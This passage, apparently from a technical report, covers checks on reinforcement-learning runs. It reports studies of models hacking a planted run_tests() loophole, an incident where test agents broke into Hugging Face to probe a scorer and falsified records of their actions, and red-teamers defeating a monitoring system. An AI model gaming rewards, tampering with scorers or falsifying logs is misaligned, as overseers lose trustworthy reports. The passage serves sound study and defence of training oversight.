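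A model can do well on a test with the loophole closed even if it learned to exploit the loophole during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompts for two models described a loophole, and both models exploited it in nearly all their answers. When the researchers removed the description from the test prompts, the hacking almost disappeared. The models had learned to cheat under particular conditions, so a team should also test with the original training prompts and the loophole open.

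Closing one loophole can leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 agent tasks. They succeeded on 22%, and one task had at least three independent exploits. The retest therefore measures only how much the model relied on the loophole the team fixed.

### A coding testbed with a planted loophole

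Researchers can measure hacking more precisely if they build the loophole themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) recommends this because a program can then check whether an action triggered a known exploit, without a judge having to interpret the action.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses an open testbed of this kind. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solves medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own function with that name, the environment runs it instead of the real tests, so a wrong program can earn full reward.

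In an earlier version of the testbed, released in December 2025, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers before training. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of its test answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct solutions that also replaced the tests.

That version used three seeds per setting, which the researchers found was too few to judge attempts to prevent hacking. Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with hacking in 40 to 60% of answers. One setting averaged 15% because a single run hacked, though none of its three runs had a rate close to 15%. A team that had trained only one seed would probably have concluded that the method worked.

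The November 2026 study trains ten seeds per setting and reports the share of runs that hack. A run counts as hacking if its hacks outnumber its correct answers, or if its accuracy falls below half the starting model's. It also scores each trained model with the loophole disabled, so a method can't look successful just because it stops the model from learning.

All ten runs hacked on the standard problems, of which the starting model solved about 20%. Only six of ten hacked on an easier set, of which it solved about 49%. With just ten runs per setting, the evidence for this difference is weak (p ≈ 0.09), and the 95% interval for the hacking rate on the easier set is 31% to 83%. But hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems, a statistically significant delay, and runs with hack detectors in the reward followed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that a model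 that often solves problems honestly gets more reward for doing so, which competes with the reward for cheating.

To check whether the four clean runs just needed more time, Wong and colleagues extended all ten runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change. Therefore, even when some runs of a recipe produce the hack, others may never do so.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Runs that end up hacking can start at very different times. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They collected 325 runs covering 33 recipes, most of them with the same run_tests() loophole. The rest had a loophole that rewarded programs for passing only the examples in the prompt.

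They trained eight recipes for Qwen3-4B with ten seeds each, then repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, or about 47 steps if one median were step 200. The average difference was 44.5% for a recipe that put the most hack-prone prompts last, and zero for one with a low learning rate. The zero is probably because most of that recipe's runs never reached the halfway mark and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Excluding that recipe raises the overall average to about 27%.

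*SimHack* is also the name of their simulator, which predicts the range of onset times before the full run. It keeps three probabilities for every training prompt: that the model answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. The researchers fit it to a few small runs, from which it learns how rewarding an answer to one prompt changes the model's behaviour on all the others. To predict a new recipe, they:

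1. Sample answers from the untrained target model to estimate its starting probabilities.
2. Have the simulator draw answers to the prompts in the order that the recipe specifies.
3. Update the probabilities according to which of those answers would earn a reward.
4. Repeat for the planned number of steps, and run the whole simulation 100 times.

Each simulation gives one onset step, so the 100 simulations give a distribution.

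The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the eight recipes for the larger one.

| Measure | Five real runs of the recipe | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Error score for early onsets (20th percentile) | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of recipes | 0.67 | 0.85 |

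The simulator predicted the typical onset better than five real runs did, although noise in the held-out runs' median accounts for part of both errors. It was barely better at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a team deciding how long it can train safely. The ten small runs together took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model took.

The researchers also used the simulator's predictions to pick four orderings of the training prompts, then trained with them. On average, hacking took over almost twice as late as with four standard orderings. Putting easy prompts first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did. This doesn't contradict Wong and colleagues' result, because they replaced hard problems with easier ones instead of leaving the hard ones until last.

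The method requires small runs in which the hack has already appeared and a reliable way to label it, so it can't predict the onset of a hack that nobody has noticed. The main tests also used the same pool of prompts for the small and large runs. The hack rates in the two coding studies are not directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues count a correct solution as a hack if it also replaces the tests with harmful ones, while Wong and colleagues put such solutions in a separate category.

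### Early checkpoints and single seeds

Finding no exploited loopholes in an early checkpoint's outputs is weak evidence that later ones will be free of them, because training can amplify behaviour too rare for a reader to notice. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI training company Prime Intellect asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word in each run.

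| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Someone who read 300 stories before training would have had a 62% chance of never seeing the word "Tuesday". Training used 128 stories per step, so the word would have appeared about once every five steps even at its starting rate, and each appearance could earn a reward.

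In this simple task, rarer words generally took longer to spread. Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate did not reliably predict how quickly hacking spread in their coding runs, where a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the halfway mark. In both studies, though, hacks that were rare at the start could become common.

A single clean seed is also weak evidence. If 60% of a recipe's runs end up hacking, as on the easier LeetCode problems, there is a 40% chance that one run will be clean and about a 6% chance that three runs will all be clean. Three clean runs are consistent with a true hacking rate as high as 63% of runs, and ten clean runs with a rate as high as 26%. Reading more outputs from one run doesn't change these figures, for the same reason that a longer test can't replace more training seeds.

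The team should sample outputs throughout training and from every run. If a suspicious pattern appears, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends counting it at a few widely spaced checkpoints, then looking more closely at the period when it becomes common. Good evidence of an onset includes a low rate at earlier checkpoints, a sharp rise, and later outputs in which the pattern still earns a reward. The researchers tested this method mostly on hacks with visible traces, such as stock phrases and templates, and it may work less well on subtler ones.

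*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports regular audits during the training of two large models. A grader also removed the reward from confirmed hacks. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, though this excludes hacks that the checks missed. Wong and colleagues found that a detector can lose its value as evidence when it is used as part of the reward, so a team should keep at least one detector out of training.

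A team that has eight runs of a recipe and time to read only 200 answers should read 25 from the last checkpoint of each run instead of 200 from one run. A run with 25 clean answers could still have a hack rate of about 11%, but reading 25 answers would almost certainly reveal a run in which most answers were hacks.

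## Verification by people outside the training team

People who did not train a model have less to gain from a good result, and they may notice a loophole the team missed. How much they can find out depends on what the team gives them.

### Four levels of checking

| What outsiders do | What they need | What they can discover | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore saved outputs | The outputs and the answer key | Errors in the scoring program | Outputs that the team left out |
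| Retest the weights | Both models and the test script | An unfair baseline, or a gain that depends on one prompt | Whether another training run would do as well |
| Repeat the training | The training code, the data and enough compute | A lucky run, or a step that the team did not describe | A hack that every run learns |
| Test with new questions | Access to both models | Memorized questions, or a recipe tuned to one benchmark | Why the gain shrank |

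Rescoring the same answers with an outside program is the easiest check, and it adds no sampling noise. If the developer reports 62% on 500 answers and the outside program gives 58%, the two programs must disagree about at least 20 answers, which someone can then read. But rescoring won't reveal whether the team generated ten sets of answers and handed over only the best.

Retesting produces new answers, so the score will change a little even if the original report was accurate. Suppose the developer and an outsider each sample one answer to the same 500 questions, and the model's solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2 × (1/6) / 500), or 2.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of up to about 5 points. If each samples 16 answers per question, a gap of more than 1.3 points needs another explanation.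 Hochlehnert and colleagues also sampled multiple answers per question when they retested published reasoning models.

The only way to test the recipe itself is to repeat the training. But a single repeat that scores a point or two lower does not refute the original result, because runs of the same recipe can vary that much.

When outsiders write new questions, both the starting model and the trained model have to answer them. If both score 15 points lower than on the old test, the new questions are probably just harder. If the trained model led by 10 points on the old test but leads by only 2 on the new one, the team may have tuned its recipe to the old test. Outsiders who can reach a model only through the developer's service send their questions to the developer when they run the test, so they should not count those questions as unseen in later tests.

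### What the team has to hand over

Verma attaches a run manifest, a small file listing the conditions behind a result, to every checkpoint and reported score. Each field is meant to prevent a particular kind of failure. For instance, one experiment was named after a 4-bit number format that the available GPUs could not run, and had actually used a different 4-bit format. The table adapts the manifest into a list of what to give an outsider.

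| Item | Problem it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the starting and trained weights | The outsider is testing a different model |
| Test script | The rules for accepting an answer have changed |
| Prompts, exactly as the model receives them | Training and testing format the prompt differently |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | The same text reaches the model as different tokens |
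| Software versions | An update has changed the results |
| Update rule, including how it averages over tokens | Two programs use one name for different calculations |
| Training data and the filter applied to it | The repeat uses different questions |
| Number format, and which copy of the model uses it | The label does not match the experiment |
| All seeds, including those of failed runs | The report leaves out bad runs |
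| Raw outputs | Nobody can trace the score to the answers behind it |

For several of these items, the manifest stores only a hash, which can't be used to rebuild the file, so the outsider also needs the files themselves. When a score doesn't reproduce, comparing two manifests is a quick way to look for the cause. Verma argues that the comparison can reveal a one-line difference that would otherwise take days to find.

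The manifest has no field for the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size (how many answers the software generates together). All three can change a score.

### Why a score can depend on the machine

Computers round numbers after each step of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model's calculations contain very long sums, which GPUs split into parts. The type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size can all change the split.

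The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and everything after that token can then differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding and a 16-bit number format. Changing the hardware and batch size shifted its accuracy by up to 9% and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a difference in an early token can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

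Those figures are the largest differences, not typical ones, but they are bigger than many reported gains from training. The paper's remedy is to store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which makes the rounding errors much smaller without doubling the memory needed for weights. Outsiders who can't match the original hardware can also compare averages over many sampled answers, which reduces the effect of any single token choice.

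### Repeating a training run exactly

Training has further sources of variation, such as the order in which the software handles requests for rollouts. With verl's normal settings, two runs with the same configuration and seed can produce different reward curves. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe a mode that makes the curves identical to the last bit. It does this in several ways:

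- It fixes the random seeds and uses deterministic versions of the GPU calculations.
- It makes each rollout independent of the others in its batch.
- It gives every request a fixed priority and sends it to a predictable server.
- If a learned model supplies the reward, that model scores one answer at a time.

The mode typically lowers training throughput by 10 to 30%, and by much more with a learned reward model. Hu and colleagues recommend it only for debugging, research and checking that a code change has not altered the results. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and the software gives a warning and continues when it encounters one. The mode also doesn't work for agents that take several turns, because their tools take a different amount of time in each run, so requests arrive in a different order.

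An exact match is strong evidence that the team's record is accurate, since even a small change to the data or settings would probably alter the curve. But it adds no evidence about other seeds, because an exact rerun repeats any luck in the original run. A team that trains three seeds and reruns each one exactly has six curves but only three independent results, so the standard error of its average is still σ/√3, not σ/√6.

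Without the deterministic mode, a rerun may end with a different score, and an outsider can't easily tell whether rounding or an undisclosed change in the recipe caused the difference. An outsider with limited compute could therefore repeat the first few dozen steps exactly, to confirm the recipe, and use the remaining compute for runs with new seeds. The exact repeat works only if the original run also used the deterministic mode, and it probably requires the same kind of hardware.

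### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders who want to examine a training run have to work inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

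METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of its first reports under this arrangement, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not whether a particular training run worked. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR used its right to disclose the redaction, so readers know that they can't check the conclusions.

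In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
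| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It works within the selected run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

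METR's assignment comes closest to checking a reinforcement learning run. Its staff can sample the relevant checkpoints, read training and test rollouts, and choose what to look for. They are searching for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, which could include reward hacking. The assignment does not include repeating the run or judging whether its score gains are real.

Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

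OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

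### Keeping the scorer out of the model's reach

Neither the developer nor an outsider can trust a score that the tested system could change. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference.

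Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they could succeed only by deceiving or altering the scorer. Within four hours, they found a cheat that would work on any of the tasks, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify it. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

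Rescoring saved outputs offers little protection here, because the outsider may receive a record that the agent has already altered. In a note from October, METR argues that developers should treat the tools that record an AI system's behaviour as security-critical. For a reinforcement learning run, this suggests the following arrangement:

1. Keep the answers, the scoring code and any passwords for the scoring machine out of the environment where the model works.
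2. When the model finishes, have a separate program copy its output to a machine that the model can't contact.
3. If the output is a program, run it in a disposable environment and compare the results somewhere else, because a submitted program could attack the scorer.
4. Record the model's actions from outside its environment, in storage that it can't change.
5. Check that the tasks can be solved honestly.

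This arrangement prevents tampering, but it does not correct a verifier that accepts wrong answers.

### What outside checks have caught and what they cost

Outsiders have found errors that the developer's own staff missed. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI systems automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing response as negative. METR also judged that the survey was too small and coarse to support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

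Outside reviewers need access to private information. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. "Less than two" was correct but would have misled most readers. In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

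Short visits can also uncover problems. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic also found some.

But these checks take too much time and money for most training runs. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Even with these resources, METR delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Outside access also gives attackers another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although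 it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

Testing only the final model can miss problems that arose earlier, though it would cost less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluation services, but a final test would also miss a reward hack that appears and disappears between two checkpoints.

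Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. OpenAI chose which dates the Hugging Face investigation would cover. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges being aware that its findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

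METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the review, so outside checks can change what a developer publishes. We lack evidence that they change training decisions. Before the outside reviewers report, a developer could record whether it plans to continue, repeat or abandon the run. It could provide some evidence by later publishing that plan alongside what it did.

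## Combining the checks into one decision

Suppose a run's test score has risen, its entropy has fallen, and a reader has found a few suspicious answers. To reach one decision, the team needs a rule that specifies which results can block the model and which only require another test.

### Seven conditions for accepting a checkpoint

Verma uses seven conditions called promotion gates. A checkpoint becomes the team's new model only if it passes all of them. The team sets the limits before the run, based on earlier runs of the same kind.

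| Condition | Requirement | If the checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out gain | Larger than variation between runs can explain | Reject it |
| Test size | At least 500 questions, and more for small gains | Test again |
| Baseline | The same script has tested the starting model | Block |
| Entropy | Above a limit for this kind of task | Test other tasks and earlier abilities |
| Variation in reward | Answers to one prompt still earn different rewards | Block |
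| Distance from the starting model (KL) | Below a limit taken from stable runs | Block if the held-out score also rose |
| Output format | No more than about 5% unreadable answers or tool calls | Block |

Low entropy blocks a checkpoint only if the reward has also stopped varying and the held-out score isn't rising.

Two of the other blocks look too strict. Rewards also stop varying when a model has solved all its training prompts. KL also grows when a model learns something useful, so a large gain with a large KL is a reason to read the model's answers rather than reject the model.

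The book is less clear about how large the gain must be. The chapter on promotion requires a gain that the available seeds can distinguish from noise, but the glossary sets the minimum at one standard deviation between seeds. A single run of a recipe that does nothing will still beat the starting model by that much about 16% of the time.

None of the seven conditions requires anyone to read answers or use an independent scorer, so a team should add both checks. Verma also recommends sending one real request through the complete system before release, because a model that writes tool calls in one format will fail if the serving software is set up for another.

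The scheme is based on one practitioner's runs, mostly with Qwen models on one to eight GPUs. Those runs are a good record of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often the conditions would reject a good checkpoint in other setups.

### Reading the reward and the held-out score together

During training, Verma reads three signals together. One is the share of groups in which every answer earns the same reward.

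| Training reward | Groups with equal rewards | Held-out score | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or some | Not yet moving | The scores may lag behind learning | Continue |
| Flat | Many | Flat | The updates contain no signal | Change the data, reward or grouping |
| Flat | Many | Rising | The model is learning from the few mixed groups | Continue, and inspect those groups |
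| Rising | Any share | Falling | Reward hacking | Stop and audit the reward |

Memorization can also produce the pattern in the last row, so the team should score new questions with both the verifier and an independent scorer before concluding that reward hacking is the cause.

### How long to wait before stopping

Verma reports that the training reward and held-out score both trail the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. Ten flat steps would therefore be almost no evidence that the model has stopped improving, and a stopping rule should wait longer than the lag.

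The evidence for that figure is weak. In the main example, a 30-billion-parameter model's validation accuracy was 1.2% at the start, 5.0% at step 10 and 29.7% at step 20. A team that gave up within the first few steps would have missed the rise, but the whole rise took less time than the supposed lag. It is also unclear what the held-out score lags behind, since a team can observe ability only through some test. The book measures the lag by shifting one curve against the other and picking the shift with the highest correlation. This can estimate the delay between two scores, but two steadily rising curves correlate well at almost any shift.

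The COMBO run is a better argument for patience. Verma stopped it near step 50, when its validation accuracy was 58.6%, because its entropy was low. After he resumed it, accuracy reached 64.5% at step 60 and about 65% at steps 70 and 80.

Verma now recommends a program that stops a run immediately if it finds invalid numbers, extreme changes in token probabilities, or too many unreadable outputs. Otherwise, it stops the run only if entropy is low, the reward hardly varies, and the held-out score hasn't risen since the last test. If only entropy is low, the program issues a warning and saves a checkpoint.

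The held-out part of this rule is weak because an unchanged model will fail to beat its previous score about half the time. Requiring a drop larger than the test's noise would be better. The program also has no rule for when the reward rises but the held-out score falls, so a team should add one.

Testing often enough can take a lot of time. For Verma's search agent, one full validation took about 68 minutes and one training step about 50 seconds, so each validation took as long as about 80 steps. The book suggests validating such agents every 500 to 1,000 steps, but then a rule that waits 100 steps will usually have no new score to use. A small set of development questions can provide scores between full validations. Thirty-six questions are enough to detect a fall from 50% to 20%, but not a fall of 5 points.

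The team loses little by waiting if it saves checkpoints, because it can still return to the earlier model. At 50 seconds per step, another 100 steps take less than an hour and a half.

### A case with mixed signals

In this invented case, a team compares a new recipe with its current one, using the same five seeds for both. Under the team's plan, the new recipe must have a true gain of at least 3 points. It succeeds if the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above 3 and fails if the interval is entirely below 3. Any other result is inconclusive.

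The five gains on the held-out test are 4.1, 2.8, 5.0, 3.6 and 1.9 points. Their mean is 3.48 and their standard deviation is 1.19, so

standard error = 1.19 / √5 = 0.53

95% interval = 3.48 ± 2.78 × 0.53, or about 2.0 to 5.0 points

Zero is far outside the interval, so the data support the claim that the new recipe improved the score. They don't support the claim of a gain of at least 3 points, because a true gain of 2.2 points would also fit the data. If the true gain were exactly 3 points, a mean at least this high would occur about 21% of the time.

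The sample plan for recipes A and B used a different rule, which required a mean above the pass mark and an interval above zero. These gains would have met that rule with a pass mark of 3 points. Either rule is reasonable, but the team can't switch to the easier one now.

The other signals are mixed:

| Signal | Concern | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy is half that of the current recipe | The model may have lost useful alternatives | Compare pass@16 |
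| Answers are 40% longer | The gain may depend on using more tokens | Compare scores at several token limits |
| The training reward is 70%, versus 55% for the current recipe | Hacking or memorization | Score new questions with both scorers |
| A reader finds 14 hacks among 200 accepted training answers | The verifier has a loophole | Fix it and train again |

The 14 hacks are 7% of the accepted answers, or about 5% of all answers, since 70% are accepted. If the current recipe produces no hacks, these account for about 5 of the 15 points by which the training reward is higher. Hacks that the reader missed, or memorized prompts, could explain part of the remaining 10 points.

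The held-out gain could come from reward hacking if the training verifier also scored the test. Suppose the new recipe scored 60.0% and the current one 56.5%. If hacks were as common on the test as in training, they would account for 4.2 points, and without them the new recipe would be 0.7 points worse than the current one.

The team's independent scorer rejects all 14 known hacks, but that is too few examples to rule out a miss rate of up to about 19% on such hacks. At that rate, missed hacks would add 0.8 points to the score, which is less than the bottom of the interval, so the verdict is still "improved". The scorer might also miss other kinds of hacks, so the team should read about 90 randomly chosen accepted answers from the new recipe's held-out test. If none are hacks, hacks probably make up less than 3.3% of accepted answers, or 2 points of a 60% score.

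The new recipe improved held-out accuracy, but the result is inconclusive under the plan, so the team keeps its current recipe. The 7% hack rate would also have ruled out success under the sample plan's 5% limit.

The team should next close the loophole and train both recipes again with new seeds, because the five old gains don't measure how a recipe performs with a different verifier. If the true gain stays near 3.5 points with the same spread, the team would need about 50 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 3 points. Before paying for those runs, the team should decide whether a gain of 2.5 points would be useful. If so, it can set a lower threshold in the new plan.

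### What many conditions cost

Suppose a scheme has seven independent checks, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good runs. The chance that a good run fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%

The checks together wrongly reject a smaller share of good runs if they tend to fail together, and that share can't exceed 35%. To keep it near 5%, each check could wrongly reject only about 0.7% of good runs, which would make each check less sensitive to real faults.

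Spotify has the same problem when it decides whether to release a product change. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) prove in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that requiring a change to pass every condition doesn't increase the risk of accepting a useless one, but it does increase the risk of rejecting a good one. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a good change passes all ten only 11% of the time.

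That calculation applies to checks that require evidence of no serious harm. Suppose a new model scores 1 point lower than the old one on a safety test, with an interval from −5 to +3 points. The model would pass a check that blocks only proven harm, but fail one that requires proof that the loss is smaller than 3 points. Small tests therefore make the first kind of check too lenient and the second too strict.

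Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more power. With G checks for harm and an acceptable overall miss rate of β, each test needs a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). For four checks and a 20% miss rate, each test needs 96% power, which takes about three-quarters more data than 80% power.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that teams often correct for the wrong number of comparisons. If either of two metrics can make a change succeed and ten others can only block it, the team should divide the 5% significance level by two, not twelve. But for decisions to stop early, the correction has to cover every metric that can raise an alarm, because any one alarm can end the experiment.

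Schultzberg also argues that wrongly passing a check for harm doesn't matter if the main metric has truly improved. This reasoning is risky in reinforcement learning, where a missed hack may be why the main metric rose. A hacking check therefore needs a high detection rate of its own.

Letting fewer checks block a model also reduces false rejections. If three of the seven can block and the other four only trigger further tests, the false rejection rate falls from 30% to 14%, as long as the further tests clear the good runs. A team can estimate its own rate by applying the rule to old runs it knows were good. Even if the rule accepts all 20 runs in a sample of 20, the true false rejection rate could be as high as 14%.

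### A cheap minimum and a fuller scheme

A small team can start with the checks in walkinglabs' *8.6 Evaluation*, part of an online course. It suggests using a fixed set of 50 to 200 questions to check that training on human preferences hasn't damaged earlier abilities. The trained model should win more than 55% of comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning, keep at least 95% of its earlier score on the fixed questions, and write answers no more than 1.3 times as long. The course describes these limits as guardrails for its exercises, not industry standards.

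The course also gives an illustrative training log, and applying the limits to it shows how easily a few sensible conditions can reject everything.

| Step | Reward | Win rate | Score on fixed questions | Length compared with start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 50% | 78% | 1.0 | Starting point |
| 200 | 0.18 | 54% | 78% | 1.04 | Fails on win rate |
| 400 | 0.31 | 56% | 76% | 1.35 | Fails on length |
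| 600 | 0.45 | 49% | 70% | 2.1 | Fails on all three |

The checkpoint at step 600 is clearly worse despite having the highest reward. The other two fail narrowly, and with 100 comparisons the difference between win rates of 54% and 56% is well within the noise. The fixed questions are also a coarse measure. If the starting model gets 39 out of 50 right, a checkpoint that gets two fewer right fails the 95% condition.

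Narrow failures like these are better treated as reasons to look more closely. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) recommends investigating when mean answer length changes by more than 30%, and treats clipping of more than 30% of updates as a sign that the updates are too large. It also warns against relying on KL alone to prevent reward hacking.

The fuller scheme is for releases that would be hard or dangerous to reverse. If the team can easily withdraw the model, the following minimum is enough.

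| Check | Cheap minimum | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both models through one script | Also test each model under its best settings |
| Held-out test | 500 questions, compared question by question | At least 1,000 new questions, several answers to each |
| Training runs | One, to judge this checkpoint only | As many per recipe as a power calculation requires |
| Reward hacking | Read 60 random accepted answers | Independent scorer, samples from every run, and a retest with known loopholes closed |
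| Earlier abilities | 50 to 200 fixed questions | Tests large enough to rule out a stated loss |
| Outside check | None | Outsiders retest the weights with their own questions |

One person could probably complete the reduced version in a day or two. It should catch a broken baseline, a large loss of ability or a common hack, but it can miss a gain of 3 points and can't show whether the recipe would work again.

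### Auditing earlier claims

A team can also apply a new rule to conclusions it reached before the rule existed. When Verma did this, the finding that accuracy on grade-school mathematics levelled off at about step 50 still held. Verma retracted a second finding, and the evidence for a third turned out to be stronger than Verma had thought.

The stronger finding was that full fine-tuning had damaged a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning in thinking mode. Verma reports a t-statistic above 5 against every comparable checkpoint. But t-statistics calculated from the book's scores are about 6 to 10 against the starting model and two others, and only 1.5 against another fully fine-tuned model, which had also become worse. These values compare single checkpoints, so they don't measure how the training recipe performs in general.

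The book contradicts itself about which claim it retracted. Chapter 93 withdraws the claim that training with the 4-bit format NF4 gives the same quality as the 16-bit format BF16. Chapter 132 keeps that claim and instead withdraws the claim that BF16 scored 6.7 points higher on AIME 2024 in thinking mode. The detailed record in an appendix agrees with chapter 132. Over four repeated tests, NF4 averaged 52.5% and BF16 averaged 50.0%.

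That result doesn't establish that the formats are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from NF4 being about 10 points worse to about 15 points better. On four other tests, the two models' scores differ by 1.6 points or less, so these two checkpoints probably perform similarly, but one training run per format isn't enough to tell whether the formats do in general.

Three of the five corrections in the appendix were unrelated to chance. Verma corrected one score from 47.0% to 17.3% after finding that the original figure belonged to another experiment. Another correction reduced several gains by one or two points because the original comparison had used the wrong starting model. The third was to an experiment named after the wrong number format. An audit should therefore trace every number back to its raw output file before anyone recalculates an interval. Verma also recommends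 marking retracted claims as retracted instead of deleting them, so that readers can see what changed.
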